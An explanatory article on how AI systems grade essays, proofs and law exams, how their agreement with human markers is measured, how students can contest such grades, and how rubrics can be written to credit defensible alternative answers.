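# Contesting and appealing grades that AI systems give to open-ended human work

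## How machines grade open-ended work and how a grade is contested

In automated grading, software marks people's work, either in place of a human marker or alongside one. Software can grade multiple-choice tests without much difficulty because it only has to compare each answer with the one right option. Essays, legal case solutions, proofs and long exam answers are harder to grade because two good answers to the same question can look nothing alike. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade law exams, Nagl (2026) calls an answer open-text when the candidate writes free prose and no answer key could list every acceptable version.

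Machines have marked some open-ended work for years. Automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, according to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's school qualifications regulator. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to written instructions, have made machine marking much easier to adopt. A teacher can paste in the marking criteria and an essay and get a mark in seconds. Developers also use graders of this kind, called reward models, to score the output of other AI systems during training.

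Most graders, human or machine, use a rubric (called a mark scheme in Britain), which sets out the criteria and points for grading an answer. A points-based rubric lists elements that deserve credit, and the grader counts how many the answer contains. A levels-based rubric describes several standards of performance, and the grader picks the description that fits best, then chooses an exact mark within that level. Some graders also compare the work with a reference answer, which is a model solution. Neither the rubric nor the reference answer can cover every defensible answer, meaning one that competent experts could accept as right or well argued, whether or not the rubric lists it.

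A false negative occurs when a grader denies credit to work that deserves it, typically a sound argument that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. Giving credit to work that doesn't deserve it is a false positive, and students who cause one on purpose, for example by padding an essay, are gaming the grader. Appeals reveal almost only false negatives, because few people contest a grade that is too high.

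### What goes into a grader and what comes out

The simplest grader applies a fixed rule. Williamson gives the example of a question whose answer is the single word "oxygen". The program awards a mark to everyone who wrote it, and the examiner judges beforehand which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts.

An essay scorer needs examples first. Its makers collect essays that humans have already marked and turn each one into a list of measurable features, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary. They then fit a formula that predicts the human mark from those features. After that, a new essay goes in and a predicted mark comes out, with no reasons attached. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, fitted a small formula of this type on 100 American school essays with marks from 1 to 6. One of its two features is unusual, the average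 mark that three LLMs gave the essay. The other is the natural logarithm of the word count:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average LLM mark) + 1.39 × ln(words)

Five cut-points, at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03, divide the range of s into the six marks. All three LLMs gave one 610-word essay a 3. Its s is about 3.7, which is above three of the cut-points, so the essay receives a 4, compared with a human mark of 5.

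When people choose a scorer's features by hand, an expert can trace exactly how it produced a mark. Many newer scorers instead use a deep neural network, which derives its own features from marked essays. Williamson points out that even experts cannot follow how the network combines these features.

Similarity graders score how closely an answer matches a reference text. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words and word sequences the two share, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. A related method matches a new answer against answers that a human has already marked. Williamson reports that this works very well where the mark depends on the presence of specific concepts, as it often does in short answers. Similarity graders have performed poorly on long prose. Nagl reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE at only .13 to .21 and with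 BERTScore at .07, where 1 means the two rank the summaries identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. A student who reaches a sound result in words that differ from the reference text loses marks.

An LLM can grade without marked examples, though it can also use them. The prompt usually contains an instruction to act as an examiner, the student's text, and a rubric, a reference answer, or both. Rangel and Davalos gave each LLM the official rubric and one essay, and restricted the output to a whole number from 1 to 6 and a short written rationale. Some rubrics apply to any essay, while others are written for one task and break the expected answer into separate criteria, often yes-or-no questions, which the LLM checks one by one. Unlike a fixed formula, an LLM may give a different mark if it grades the same essay again.

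Pairwise comparison drops the mark altogether. Two answers to the same task go in, and a verdict on which is better comes out. A single verdict is worth little, so the grader compares each answer with many others, and a statistical model converts the wins and losses into positions on a common scale. In the usual model the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their positions a and b:

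P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two pieces at the same position on the scale each have a 50% chance of being judged better, and a gap of one unit gives the higher piece a 73% chance. The program picks the positions that make the observed verdicts most likely. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report on the school writing assessments their company runs this way. Two human judges of creative writing agree on the better piece about 85% of the time, and the company's AI judges agree with the human ones 82 to 83% of the time. Nagl objects that a ranking provides neither reasons tied to criteria nor a grade that would hold in a different cohort. Someone still has to decide where on the scale a pass begins.

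### Measuring agreement with human marks

To validate an AI grader, researchers usually run it on work that humans have already marked and compare the marks. Exact agreement is the share of answers that received the same mark from both. Adjacent agreement also counts answers whose marks differ by one point. Both measures can make a grader look more accurate than it is. In the sample that Rangel and Davalos used, 85% of the essays had a human mark of 2, 3 or 4, so a program that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point of the human mark on 85% of them.

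Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard measure in essay scoring, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement to expect if the machine had dealt out the same marks at random:

κ = 1 − [Σ w(i,j) × O(i,j)] / [Σ w(i,j) × E(i,j)], with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here K is the number of levels on the scale, and O(i,j) is the number of answers that received mark i from the human and mark j from the machine. E(i,j) is the number expected by chance, which is the human's total of i marks times the machine's total of j marks, divided by the number of answers. The weight w is zero when the marks match and grows with the square of the difference between them.

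Suppose a human and a machine both mark ten essays on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Human gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Human gives 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The human and the machine agree on eight essays and differ by one level on two. A one-level difference has a weight of (1/2)² = 0.25, so the observed disagreement is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. By chance, we would expect 4.8 essays one level apart and 0.8 essays two levels apart, so the expected disagreement is 4.8 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. If the machine had given a 3 instead of a 2 to the essay that the human marked 1, exact agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would fall to 0.44. A machine that gave all ten essays a 2 would have a kappa of zero, even though it would match the human on six essays and never differ by more than one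 level.

Testing programmes generally accept an automated scorer with a kappa above .70 and regard .80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run, on 1,000 essays. The best reached a kappa of .604, compared with .745 between two human markers on the same collection. Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model from Anthropic, reached .748, but on only 50 essays, with a 95% confidence interval of .588 to .853. That result does not prove parity with human markers, and the open-weight result does not establish a limit on the technology.

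University work has proved harder to grade. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three leading LLMs of March 2026 mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best method's agreement with human marks reached a kappa of .616 at Cambridge, .420 at Nottingham and .345 at Manchester Metropolitan. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the same project, found that the combined AI marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63%, 53% and 35% of the work respectively. The best-performing model also varied by university, so a good result at one university is weak evidence of how well AI marking will work at another.

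An AI grader's results depend a good deal on what the prompt contains. Nagl collects figures from Al Zubaer and colleagues (2026), who had GPT-5 grade German law scripts. Adding a sample solution and a grading scheme to the prompt raised its agreement (kappa) from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so their effect needs to be checked locally.

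In both of the large comparisons, LLM graders crowded their marks into the middle of the scale. The LLMs that Rangel and Davalos tested gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans had given a 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans had given a 1. This error is systematic, meaning that it recurs for the same kind of answer rather than occurring at random, and it harms the best writers most. Corsi and colleagues averaged the three models' marks, but the compression remained because all three models shared it.

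### Disagreement among human markers

All these figures use human marks as the standard, but human marks of open-ended work are themselves inconsistent. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, collected 80 answers to one contracts question from 16 American law schools and had law professors (17, by Nagl's count) grade them all. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, meaning that 58% of the variation in grades came from real differences between the answers rather than from who graded them. The average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of .96, because individual quirks cancel out when grades are averaged. By a standard formula, if one grader has reliability r, the mean of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives .96 for r = .58 and k = 17.

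Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"), gave 15 scripts from a German mock exam for beginning law students to 23 markers, and each script received 15 or 16 independent grades. The markers had a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Only 42% of grades could be expected to fall within one point of the script's average.

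Noise of this size limits how closely a machine's marks can agree with a professor's. Even if a machine always gave an answer its true mark, the one an endless panel of professors would settle on, its marks would correlate with one professor's at no more than the square root of that professor's reliability, which for .58 is about .76. The shortfall would be due to the professor's error but would count against the machine. Agreement figures can also make a machine look better than it is. A machine's agreement with the average of several humans is often higher than the agreement between two humans because an average is less noisy than a single mark. Nagl finds that studies reporting both figures seldom compare them on the same basis.

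A more serious problem with agreement is that a grader can predict human marks without measuring what the humans were looking for. Klein and Hart found that students' law school admission test scores, combined with the length of their answers, correlated .68 with the professors' average grade, a prediction that didn't require reading the answers. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to convert word counts into marks, and length alone then reached a kappa of .688, higher than any open-weight LLM they tested. Williamson holds that agreement alone supports only a claim to predict the human mark.

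### Contesting a grade

Kappa measures agreement across a whole set of marks, so it cannot show whether one student's essay got the grade it deserved. For that, the student needs some way to object. A decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge a decision and have it changed, so an objections form that never alters a grade does not make a system contestable. Williamson records that the British government's five principles for regulating AI include "contestability and redress".

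Suppose a machine gives a history essay 3 marks out of 6, and the student believes it deserves 5. The student might first ask for the reasons, which would not in itself change the mark. If the machine used a formula based on chosen features, an expert can explain the mark completely, though a historian would not accept "the essay was short" as a reason. An LLM will generate a fluent rationale on request, but the rationale may not describe what produced the mark. Williamson reports a consensus among regulators that automatically generated explanations need careful assessment before anyone relies on them.

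A rescore is a second grading of the same work. A student can get one without making an argument, and some are automatic. In one common arrangement, a second human grades the script if the machine's mark and the first human's differ by a set amount. The result depends largely on who or what does the second grading. A fixed formula returns the same number every time, and LLMs usually do too. When the OPRAISE project had its three models mark a sample of essays again over five days, two of them repeated their own marks in 98 and 99% of cases, and the third in 84%. Sending the essay to a different model is of limited help, because the models agree with each other more than they do with people. Rangel and Davalos found 36 essays on which at least two-thirds of their models differed from the human mark by two points or more, and 64% of those essays had a human mark of 5 or 6. A rescore is a reasonable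 remedy for random error, but if the history essay lost marks to compression, a second machine will probably give it another 3.

An appeal is a formal request, on stated grounds, that the examining body reconsider a grade. The student has to say what went wrong. For example, a student might argue that their essay attributes a war to a shortage of credit, a view respectable historians hold, but the rubric lists only dynastic and religious causes. Whoever decides the appeal has to address that argument, and a new score alone does not answer it. German examination law separates this duty from the duty to give reasons. According to Nagl, a substantiated objection obliges the examiners themselves to reconsider their evaluation, and they cannot provide a written statement of reasons instead.

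A procedural complaint challenges how an essay was marked rather than the judgement of its merit. The student might object that the system processed an incomplete upload, or that half the class had a different version of the rubric. If the complaint succeeds, the student may get only a re-mark, which can produce the same grade. When a human marks the essay, such a complaint is fairly easy to distinguish from a dispute over academic judgement, meaning an evaluation that requires expert opinion. The distinction is less clear when software does the marking. Corsi and colleagues found that the agreement between machine and human marks depended on the model and the prompt, both of which were chosen before any student submitted work. A poorly chosen prompt is a procedural fault, but to the student it looks like a low opinion of the essay. OPRAISE warns that universities that use AI in marking,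 in any role, may have to revise their appeal processes.

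## What happens to a defensible answer the rubric did not foresee

Consider again the student whose history essay blames a war on a shortage of credit, when the rubric lists only dynastic and religious causes. Suppose a panel of historians would give the essay 5 marks out of 6. An automated grader may well give it fewer, and the reason depends on what the grader compares the essay with.

### How each kind of grader refuses credit

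A program that grades by a fixed rule credits only the wordings on its list, so a correct wording that the examiner forgot to include scores zero.

An essay scorer works from measurable features rather than a list of causes, so a good essay loses marks when its features resemble those of weak ones. For example, the formula that Rangel and Davalos fitted combines an average LLM mark with the word count. If two essays both have an average LLM mark of 5, one that runs to 600 words gets s = 4.83 and a final mark of 5, while one that makes its case in 200 words gets s = 3.31 and a final mark of 3. Longer school essays tend to get better marks, so the formula does reasonably well on average, but it marks down a student who reaches a sound conclusion with a shorter argument.

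Similarity graders penalise wording that differs from the reference answer and reward copying it. On some kinds of work, these faults hardly show in the averages. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared three word-overlap measures with human grades on 45 case solutions and found correlations of .68 to .72, far above ROUGE's .13 to .21 on legal summaries. This is probably because German case solutions follow a fixed template and the good ones cite the same statutes. Overlap is then a fair proxy for quality when good solutions resemble the reference, but it gives misleadingly low scores to good solutions that don't.

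An LLM can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but if its prompt includes a reference answer, it may still treat a difference in substance as an error. *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. In the experiment, five LLMs marked AI-written answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. In one condition the models received the correct solution. In another they received a solution that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for instance by flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten. A correct answer then conflicted with the reference, as a defensible answer that nobody foresaw would.

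Corrupting the reference solution lowered the rank correlation between the models' combined marks and human marks from .88 to .77, and made the marks themselves less accurate. So the models did check the physics to some extent, but a wrong reference still distorted their marking, even though the core marking prompt told them to credit an alternative method if it was "clearly correct". The corrupted solutions contained crude errors, and most of the questions were worth only one or two marks. A grader may rely more on the reference when marking a long essay, because an unfamiliar argument is harder to verify than a sign in an equation.

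With a rubric, the LLM checks the answer criterion by criterion, and an unforeseen argument matches none of them. The argument earns nothing, and the student also loses the points for the expected arguments that are missing. Nagl gives an example from law. Suppose question A is worth four points and decides whether the candidate needs to address step B, which is worth six. A candidate who defensibly answers A in the negative never reaches B, and so can earn at most four points out of ten. Each of the grader's verdicts is accurate, including the verdict that step B is missing, but the total is wrong, so checking the verdicts one at a time would not reveal the error.

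### Skipped steps and different strategies in proofs

Proofs are a useful test because two correct proofs of the same claim can have little in common. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied grading in an undergraduate course on economics and computing at a private American university. They took the hardest proof question from a mid-semester assignment, which had five parts that built on one another, and drew 30 submissions at random. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an LLM pipeline each graded every submission independently. In the pipeline, two copies of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, each chose a rubric item, and a third copy picked the better of the two. The prompt contained the problem, the rubric, the instructor's solution and the student's answer.

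For each part, the graders chose one item from a rubric for the quality of the solution and one from a rubric for the quality of the writing.

| Pair of graders | Solution quality | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistant | 86.67% | 95.33% |
| Graduate assistant and LLM | 67.33% | 82.00% |
| Undergraduate assistant and LLM | 62.67% | 78.67% |

Grading thirty submissions with five parts each required 150 decisions on solution quality. The graduate assistants and the LLM differed on 49 of them, 20 of which were on the last part. On that part, the two human graders agreed 93% of the time, while the LLM agreed with either of them 33% of the time. Later parts are harder to grade because the grader has to decide how to treat a step that rests on an earlier mistake. Mahinpei and her co-authors think human graders use discretion here that the LLM did not reproduce.

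They also read through the disagreements to find their causes. Often the LLM had found a real mistake but chosen a lower rubric item than the assistant did, apparently because the two distinguished major from minor errors differently. The LLM also marked down proofs that skipped steps, even when the course's conventions allowed this. It sometimes compared a proof with the instructor's solution and lowered the mark because the student's approach was significantly different.

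Only the last of these is a clear case of refusing credit to an unforeseen method. It shows that this kind of error occurs in real coursework, but the study does not count how often. In the disputes over severity, the LLM may sometimes have been right, since when two human graders disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error. The 67% figure therefore does not mean that the LLM wronged a third of the students. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 47% to 83%, and o3-mini is well behind current models.

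The complaint about skipped steps deserves more attention than it usually gets, because no rubric lists everything a lecturer has told students they may leave out, and a grader that did not attend the lectures cannot know. In a second part of the study, teaching assistants compared the LLM's feedback with human feedback, and one of them answered a request for more detail with "Don't think additional explanations are required". An unusual proof probably suffers more from this than a standard one, because a grader can fill a small gap in a familiar argument from memory but not in a new one.

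### Asking for more generous marking

If LLM graders are too strict, an obvious response is to tell them to be more lenient. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tried this on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions and about 28 scripts. They ran six LLM configurations under two sets of instructions. The strict set required explicit evidence and complete justification. In early runs with this set, the LLMs withheld credit for partly correct reasoning, so they added a permissive set, which allowed credit for valid ideas even when the notation or wording was imperfect.

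The permissive instructions brought the marks from all six configurations closer to the human marks. The average error per question fell from 2.48 points to 1.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, which improved the most, and from 2.22 to 1.89 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended, which improved the least. But the ranking of the students did not reliably improve. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, the correlation between its exam totals and the human totals fell from .58 to .34.

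These two results are compatible. Suppose one student deserves 10 points and another deserves 6, and a harsh grader gives them 6 and 4. The average error is 3 points. A more generous grader gives both students 8, which reduces the average error to 2 points but removes the difference between their marks. Raising everyone's marks will reduce the error of any grader that is too harsh, whether or not the extra marks go to the students who earned them.

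In the experiment, strict instructions made these models harsher than the human graders. Sapkota and Murshed did not separate the answers by method, so their results don't show whether permissive instructions helped the models recognise correct solutions that the rubric had left out. They note that a rubric written before anyone has seen the students' work may omit valid strategies, and that a permissive grader may credit reasoning that isn't there.

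That second risk remains even when the grader has good materials. Nagl describes a Polish study in which Karp and colleagues gave an LLM judge an examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The LLM gave three AI-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with marks between 8 and 37. A general instruction to be generous doesn't help a grader distinguish sound departures from the rubric from unsound ones, so the rubric has to specify what makes an alternative acceptable.

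### An LLM judge with permission to credit alternatives

The BenGER judge had this more specific kind of instruction. Its prompt described the reference solution as the benchmark, but instructed the judge to award comparable points to a defensible alternative that fitted the facts of the case and was soundly reasoned.

To check the judge, Nagl and colleagues used 15 exam-style cases with three solutions each, one written by a person unaided, one by a person working with AI, and one by an LLM. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing where it came from. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the same solutions on ten general criteria worth 100 points in total. Its scores correlated .76 with the reviewers' average on the solutions by people and .64 on those by LLMs. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, with an average gap of 23.9 points between their highest and lowest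 scores for the same solution.

Nagl and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement was concentrated on presentation and on results that a solution had reached by a different reasoning path from the reference. The first part is well supported but not very important, since the three criteria for organisation, terminology and formal correctness carry only 10 of the 100 points. The second part matters much more but has weaker support, because it is an interpretation of the scores on individual criteria. Agreement on whether the result was correct was .76 for solutions by people and .62 for solutions by LLMs, of which there were only 15. Nobody sorted the solutions by whether they followed the reference path, so the study does not show how either group fared.

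Some evidence also points the other way. If the judge simply preferred text that resembled the reference, it should have been more generous than the human reviewers towards solutions that shared many words with it. It was less generous towards them, with correlations between −.43 and −.54. Nagl and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had no bias towards the style of the reference, but that conclusion seems premature. LLM graders tend to crowd their marks into the middle of the scale, and the BenGER judge may well have done the same. It gave the weakest model's solutions an average of 37.8 points, while human reviewers gave a small sample of them 19.9. Because the good solutions were also the ones that overlapped most with the reference, this compression alone could produce the negative correlations. The correlations therefore don't show how the judge treats a good solution that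 looks unusual.

The judge may still mark down a defensible alternative despite the general instruction to credit alternatives, because three of its ten criteria refer to the reference solution. These cover whether the main results match the reference or are defensibly equivalent to it, whether the candidate recognised the essential problems in the task or the reference solution, and whether the emphasis matches the reference. Only the criterion for results explicitly allows for alternatives. In an invented example that stays within the bands described in the prompt, a solution deserves 66 points, including 18 of 20 for results and 9 of 10 each for recognising the problems and for emphasis. If the judge treats the solution's different path as a mistake, it might award 8, 6 and 6 instead. The total would then drop to 50, which lowers the grade from 8 to 4, the lowest pass on the German scale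 from 0 to 18.

### When the examiners themselves disagree

In the cases so far, each answer had a correct mark that the AI grader could fail to give. But competent examiners sometimes interpret the grading rules differently, and then it matters whose interpretation the grader reproduces.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, studied this using a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 essay answers, and all of them had the question, the official grading regulation and the model answer. Under the regulation, graders judge whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer earns 0 to 1 points if its reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if its reasoning is good.

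The examiners broadly agreed on 12 of the 15 answers. The other three came from a question about a company that had changed its directors. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the exception for third parties acting in good faith, which is decisive in the model answer. Examiner A gave these answers 1 or 2 points, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8, and the regulation does not determine who is right. One candidate had discussed good faith at some length without naming the section. Examiner A considered the omission fatal and gave the answer 1 point, but Examiners B and C thought the substance was there and gave it 7 and 8.

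The LLMs mostly agreed with B and C. On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 averaged 5 points or more, three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33. Even GPT-5.4 Nano gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5, so none of the 26 consistently followed A's minority reading. A model's size, price and developer did not explain which reading its grades matched.

The graders in this study disagreed about how to read the same answer, and no candidate had taken an unconventional approach. The study therefore does not show that LLMs reject unconventional answers. The LLMs preferred the majority reading, which helped these three candidates because the minority reading was harsher.

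The result still matters for defensible answers because an institution that picks the LLM whose grades agree most with its examiners' will tend to pick one that follows the majority. A model that graded as A did would score worse. If the minority reading had been the generous one, the same procedure would have selected a grader that refused the credit. A second opinion from another LLM would probably not have helped, since few of the 26 dissented. This evidence comes from three disputed answers and three examiners, so the "majority" is two people. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also acknowledge that their count of 22 depends on where they drew the line between the readings.

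### Why high agreement can hide the problem

Suppose an LLM decides whether each of 1,000 answers deserves credit, and 20 of them are defensible but take an approach that the rubric does not mention. The LLM grades the other 980 correctly but gives no credit to these 20. Its agreement with the correct grades is 98%, which would look excellent in a validation report, even though it misgraded every defensible answer that the rubric did not foresee.

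Kappa does not help detect this problem. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 answers deserve credit and the LLM credits 600 of them. Chance alone would produce 476 disagreements, and the LLM has 20, so kappa is 1 − 20/476, or about .96, well above the .80 that counts as strong.

A second grader might also make 20 errors, but at random. On average, fewer than one of these errors will fall on the 20 unusual answers, so it will grade about 98% of those answers correctly. The first grader is certain to deny credit for an unusual but sound answer, while the second is almost certain to give it. The overall agreement figure is the same for both graders, so it cannot show that the first one's errors are systematic.

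Spot checks are not much better. If an examiner regrades 50 of the 1,000 answers at random, the sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the unusual ones. On average it will contain one, and a single disagreement in 50 is easy to dismiss as noise. To estimate the error rate for unusual answers, the examiner has to search for them specifically.

The example also assumes that the grades used for comparison are correct, but in practice they come from human markers. If those markers also refused credit to the same 20 answers, measured agreement would rise to 100% because they had made the same mistake as the LLM.

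### Human graders miss alternatives too

AI graders probably do mark some defensible answers wrong because the rubric did not foresee them. An expert who marks without a rubric can recognise a sound argument that nobody anticipated, but experts working this way are inconsistent. Rubrics make them more consistent, but Nagl notes that a human using an analytic rubric, which splits the expected answer into separate criteria, credits an alternative only if the rubric lists it or the marker is willing to depart from it. A marker who follows such a rubric to the letter will make the same mistake as the machine. In 1991, long before LLMs were used for grading, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that examiners must not mark a defensible, soundly argued answer wrong.

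In the Thai mock exam, a candidate's score could depend heavily on which human examiner marked the answer. Each examiner was the main marker for one question, and the question with the disputed answers went to B, who gave them 7, 7 and 6. If it had gone to A, the same candidates would have received 1, 1 and 2. The three-question paper was worth 30 points and the conventional pass mark was 15, so a difference of four to six points could easily have decided whether someone passed.

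For some kinds of work, it is unclear what would count as a wrongly refused mark. Yeadon and colleagues also had five experienced markers grade sets of short physics essays. The average rank correlation between two markers was .054, so one marker's ranking was almost useless for predicting another's. When an LLM gives such an essay a low mark, experts may not agree on whether the mark is wrong.

None of this excuses an automated grader's errors, but the grader should be judged by whether it refuses credit to defensible answers more often than the people it would replace. It could plausibly do more damage even at the same rate, because human markers differ in what they overlook, while one LLM overlooks the same things in every script. An examiner like B may give credit to an answer that an examiner like A would fail. But this argument needs evidence about actual rates, and in law at least,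 that evidence does not exist.

Nagl's review covers academic databases, legal education journals, and German and EU case law up to 12 October 2026, in English and German. It includes studies that graded open-text legal answers automatically and reported how, or whether, they had compared the grader with humans. The main table lists nineteen evaluations. Nagl also sorted grading methods into eight families, from unaided human marking to pairwise comparison, and rated each against eight requirements drawn from measurement theory and law. One of these requirements is credit for defensible alternative answers.

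Nagl's main positive finding is that a rubric written for the specific task does more than anything else to make an LLM's grades match human ones, though it does not always help. Nagl also finds that few studies report how well the human graders agreed among themselves. The review rates similarity graders and LLMs with a single reference answer as failing the requirement on alternative solutions. It lists LLMs with general criteria, LLMs with task-specific rubrics, and pairwise comparison as "not tested". Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested with alternative solutions.

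Nagl says the ratings are one author's reading of uneven evidence, and the negative rating for reference-based LLMs relies on how BenGER, a study Nagl also led, is interpreted. The gap is harder to dispute, and it limits what can be claimed for the most promising method, because the rubric-based graders that agree best with humans are among those nobody has tested on this point.

Such a test would not be technically difficult. Nagl proposes taking a real answer, rewriting it to follow a defensible alternative path, and checking that it keeps its credit. The hard part is for an expert to write a version as good as the original and decide, before the grader sees it, how far the mark may move.

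## Writing a rubric that can credit alternative answers

An automated grader is much more likely to credit a defensible alternative answer if the rubric leaves room for one, and whoever writes the rubric decides whether it does before any student sits the exam. Nagl sets out the main decisions for law exams. English exam boards face many of the same decisions in mathematics, where the markers are human.

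### Points for arguments or for results

A rubric can give points for reaching a particular result or for arguing well for a result. Nagl recommends giving points for the argument, because points for bare results penalise defensible alternatives and reward guessing. For example, a history essay that blames a war on a shortage of credit can't meet the criterion "names a religious cause", but it can meet "supports a cause with evidence from the decade before the war" and "weighs that cause against a rival explanation".

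In mathematics, the advice is nearly the opposite. Good answers usually reach the same result by different routes, so awarding points for the result protects students who use an unusual method, who could lose points if the rubric required particular steps. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), written for an exam that English pupils take at about 16, generally gives a correct answer full marks unless the question asks for working. A rubric's author therefore needs to work out what varies between good answers to the question and award points for what they have in common.

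The drawback of crediting arguments is that the grader must judge whether they are complete. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student who wrote a fragment of an alternative method and left the second part of the question blank. An LLM judge treated the fragment as a finished solution and gave roughly full credit for the first part. The expert gave the whole answer 1 mark out of 14 because the expert's rubric required explicit steps. A criterion that credits arguments should specify what a complete one contains.

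### Separate paths, and steps that never arise

If the author of a rubric foresees two routes to an answer, the rubric can list both. One AQA question asks whether an amount of 90,000 passes 100,000 after rising by 3% one year and 8% the next. A student can work year by year and reach 100,116, or multiply 1.03 by 1.08 to get 1.1124 and compare that with 100,000 ÷ 90,000, which is about 1.111. Both routes carry three marks and take about the same work, so students have no reason to complain that one is favoured.

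Legal paths can differ greatly in length. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and step B is worth six. Suppose Nora defensibly answers no to A and argues it perfectly, so she never reaches B. Yusuf answers yes to A, argues it equally well, and earns four of the six points on B.

| | Points on A | Points on B | Total of ten | Total rescaled to the steps that arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
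| Nora (no) | 4 of 4 | does not arise | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Yusuf (yes) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |

Marked out of ten, Nora gets 40% for a flawless answer. Marking her out of four instead gives her full marks and puts her ahead of Yusuf, who argued A just as well and also showed he could handle most of B. Future candidates would also learn to answer "no" whenever the next step looks hard.

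To treat Nora fairly, the grader first has to record why B is missing. Nagl wants to separate four outcomes: the criterion is not met, it is not applicable, the grader is uncertain, or a technical check failed. A yes-or-no rubric records all four as "no". But marking B "not applicable" doesn't settle Nora's total, as the table shows. The examiner still needs a rule that gives both paths comparable chances to earn points.

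One option is to give the negative path its own steps worth six points, such as answering the best argument for the other side and working out what follows from the denial. Nagl's standard is that the steps on each path should carry equal weight for equal performance, which need not mean equal length. Another option is to ask every candidate to discuss B on the assumption that A had gone the other way. German law exams call this a *Hilfsgutachten*, or auxiliary opinion. This seems safer because all candidates then do the same work, but the examiner has to put it in the question, since a grader can't add it afterwards.

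A candidate might also hedge by arguing both ways. Under Nagl's rule, the grader must not pick whichever path scores best. AQA's markers assess each attempt, and the student loses marks for an incorrect one.

### Solutions that nobody foresaw

*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that teaching assistants often gave partial credit for a student's own defensible method, and concludes that a rubric covering all such cases for several hundred students would be impractical. Exam boards use a general rule instead. AQA tells markers to credit any valid method. Cambridge OCR, another English board, asks for "equivalent marks for equivalent work" and, since the November 2024 exams, has added that markers should consult the team leader when in doubt.

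Nagl suggests a bounded allowance, for instance up to a tenth of the points, which the grader can give for an unforeseen but sound solution if they write down the reason. Without the limit, each grader could reward a general impression, which would bring back the inconsistency that the rubric was meant to remove. In the example of A and B, a tenth is only one point, which would raise Nora from four to five. The allowance suits an answer that mostly follows the rubric and adds one good argument that isn't on it, but it is too small to make up the points lost by an answer that takes a different approach.

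Answers that the rubric doesn't cover should go to a person. Before marking begins, AQA's markers study a number of scripts and agree how to treat alternatives that the mark scheme doesn't cover. If an unusual answer turns up later, the marker must refer it to the Lead Examiner. If a rubric proves defective during grading, Nagl also requires the examiner to issue a new version and regrade every affected script. Without regrading, two students with the same unforeseen solution could get different marks because one script was graded before the rubric changed and the other after.

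### Errors that carry forward

A follow-on error is a later step that is wrong only because of an earlier one. Deducting marks for both punishes one mistake twice, which German examination law forbids.

AQA's mark scheme uses "follow-through" to credit correct work that builds on an earlier mistake. In one question, students find c from 15 = 3² + c, which gives 6, and then calculate 7² + c, which gives 55. They get one mark for the equation, one for adding "their 6" (the value they found for c) to 7², and one for 55. A student who writes the right equation but slips and gets c = 5 will finish with 54 and lose only the last mark. However, the second mark depends on the first, so a student who starts from a wrong equation gets nothing for carrying on correctly.

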